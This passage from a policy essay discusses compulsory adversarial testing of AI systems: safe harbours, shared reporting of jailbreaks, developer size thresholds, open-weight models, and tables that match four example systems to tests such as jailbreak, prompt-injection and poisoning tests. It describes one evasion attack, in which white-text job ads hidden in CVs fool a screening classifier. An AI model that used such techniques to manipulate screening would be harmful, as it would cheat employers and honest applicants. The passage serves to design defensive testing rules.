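In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if others bring claims. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic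 have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes. The EU's code of practice protects only evaluators to whom a company has given access.

### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

A jailbreak found in one model often works on others, yet a researcher may have no common place to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes creating one. As Majumdar and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard form, follow agreed rules for testing and have safe-harbour protection. A coordination centre would tag each report with the products and harms involved and send it to everyone subscribed to those tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports on its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports on cybersecurity.

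This would have helped with the pattern behind EchoLeak. The centre would hold information valuable to attackers, so it would need to strictly limit who could see an unrepaired flaw.

HackerOne's safe harbour covers part of the proposal, but it doesn't pass a report from one company to its competitors. State reporting rules concern critical safety incidents, and a jailbreak that works on five models may not count as one. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. United States law doesn't yet generally require either the full safe harbour or the shared reporting system.

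### What small firms and open-weight developers can do

Size thresholds protect small firms, but which developers they cover depends on whether a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold or only one. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Its licensed verifiers would examine only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, if its models also exceed the compute threshold.

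A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year, gave its models away and earned $40 million over three years would be exempt from the bill's duties for large developers, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. Exempting developers with low revenue could therefore leave out an open-weight developer whose models are as dangerous as any company's.

Open-weight developers can't meet every duty that suits a closed service. Khan notes that they can't observe incidents once other people run the model, so rules on incident reporting effectively leave them out. But they can run a fine-tuning test before release, when they can still decide to withhold the model.

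Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the chip maker Nvidia organised a letter against limits on open-weight models in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google signed it within days. Anthropic didn't sign. In the headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Mandatory testing could amount to a ban if passing required protection against every later change to a model, which nobody can provide. Open models also help outside researchers, who can attack them on their own machines without fear of losing an account.

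The law could require a small firm building on somebody else's model to test the parts it controls, such as tool permissions and passwords. It would make little sense for each of a thousand firms to repeat months of weapons-related tests on the same model.

### Does compulsory testing become paperwork?

Majumdar and colleagues think much AI red teaming already has this problem, because it focuses on flaws in a model and neglects the people, software and decisions around it. They want critical questions asked at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, starting with whether the task needs AI. They warn that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a process for turning findings into repairs.

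Their remedy is hard to put into law. An inspector can confirm that a meeting took place but not that anyone thought critically in it, and a form with seven headings could produce more paperwork than a form with one. The repairs are easier to inspect. A rule could require each finding to have a named owner, a deadline, and either a successful retest or a reason for leaving the flaw in place. An inspector could then repeat a sample of the attacks. If a fifth of a company's repairs had failed and the inspector chose ten at random from a long list, the chance of catching at least one would be:

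1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

British banks still had weak passwords after a decade of compulsory tests, so even a serious testing programme doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. But the tests found real weaknesses, which a purely written exercise would probably have missed.

### Four systems against six tests

The differences are easiest to see in particular systems. Suppose a streaming service has a film recommender, an employer uses a small classifier to screen CVs, a company has an office agent that reads e-mail, and a laboratory offers a frontier model. This is what the AI Act asks of each:

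| Test | Film recommender | CV-screening classifier | Office agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | None | Implied from December 2027 | None | General duty |
| Jailbreak | None | Not applicable | None | Named in the code of practice |
| Prompt injection | None | Not applicable | None | General duty |
| Poisoning simulation | None | Implied from December 2027 | None | General duty at most |
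| Penetration test | None | Implied from December 2027 | None | Close equivalent in the code |
| Red-team exercise | None | Not named | None | An example in the code |

"Implied" means the system must withstand such attacks but the law doesn't name the test. "General duty" means the requirement for adversarial testing, which doesn't list attacks. The code is voluntary.

The next table extends each position to all four systems, although most of its supporters had only frontier models in mind.

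| Position | Film recommender | CV-screening classifier | Office agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty to be secure | General security | Nothing beyond the 2027 duty | Resistance to injection, by any test | Licensed verifiers choose the tests |
| Named tests, no pass mark | Penetration test | Evasion, poisoning and penetration tests | Injection and penetration tests | Jailbreak, injection, data-pipeline and penetration tests, and a red-team exercise |
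| Named tests with a pass mark | Known serious flaws repaired | Limit on wrongly shortlisted CVs | No unapproved route for private data | Possible block on release |
| Baseline plus tiers | Short security test | Baseline plus evasion and poisoning | Baseline plus injection, because of its access | All relevant tests, with skilled outsiders |

The positions differ on whether a minor system like the film recommender needs any test. Someone could poison its data by creating false accounts to promote a bad film, but viewers would lose little more than the time spent watching it. A break-in could expose millions of viewing histories, so a short security test is worth more than a poisoning simulation.

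The CV classifier needs an evasion test that reflects what applicants do. Testers could take 200 CVs that the classifier rejects, add the job advertisement in white text, and count how many it then shortlists. If it shortlists 30, the attack success rate is 15 per cent, and the employer should remove invisible text before the classifier reads the file. If the law required robustness testing but named no test, the employer could test random spelling mistakes instead. If a language model did the screening, it would also need a prompt injection test.

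The positions differ most over the office agent, for which the AI Act names none of the six tests. Zhou recommends separate tests for an assistant's guardrails, the code that assembles its prompts and the surrounding application, and counts insiders and curious users among the possible attackers. A requirement that names injection testing would be the most useful addition to the present rules. A pass mark would work better for the agent's permissions than for its model, because a tester can check whether private data can leave by an unapproved route, while a model that resists 300 injections may still fail on the next one.

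Most positions would require similar work from the frontier model's testers, and the main disagreement is about what happens after a bad result. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company would publish the findings and could still release the model, while under Anthropic's options, a court could block the release. Even the strictest position should limit poisoning tests to the data pipeline and smaller models.
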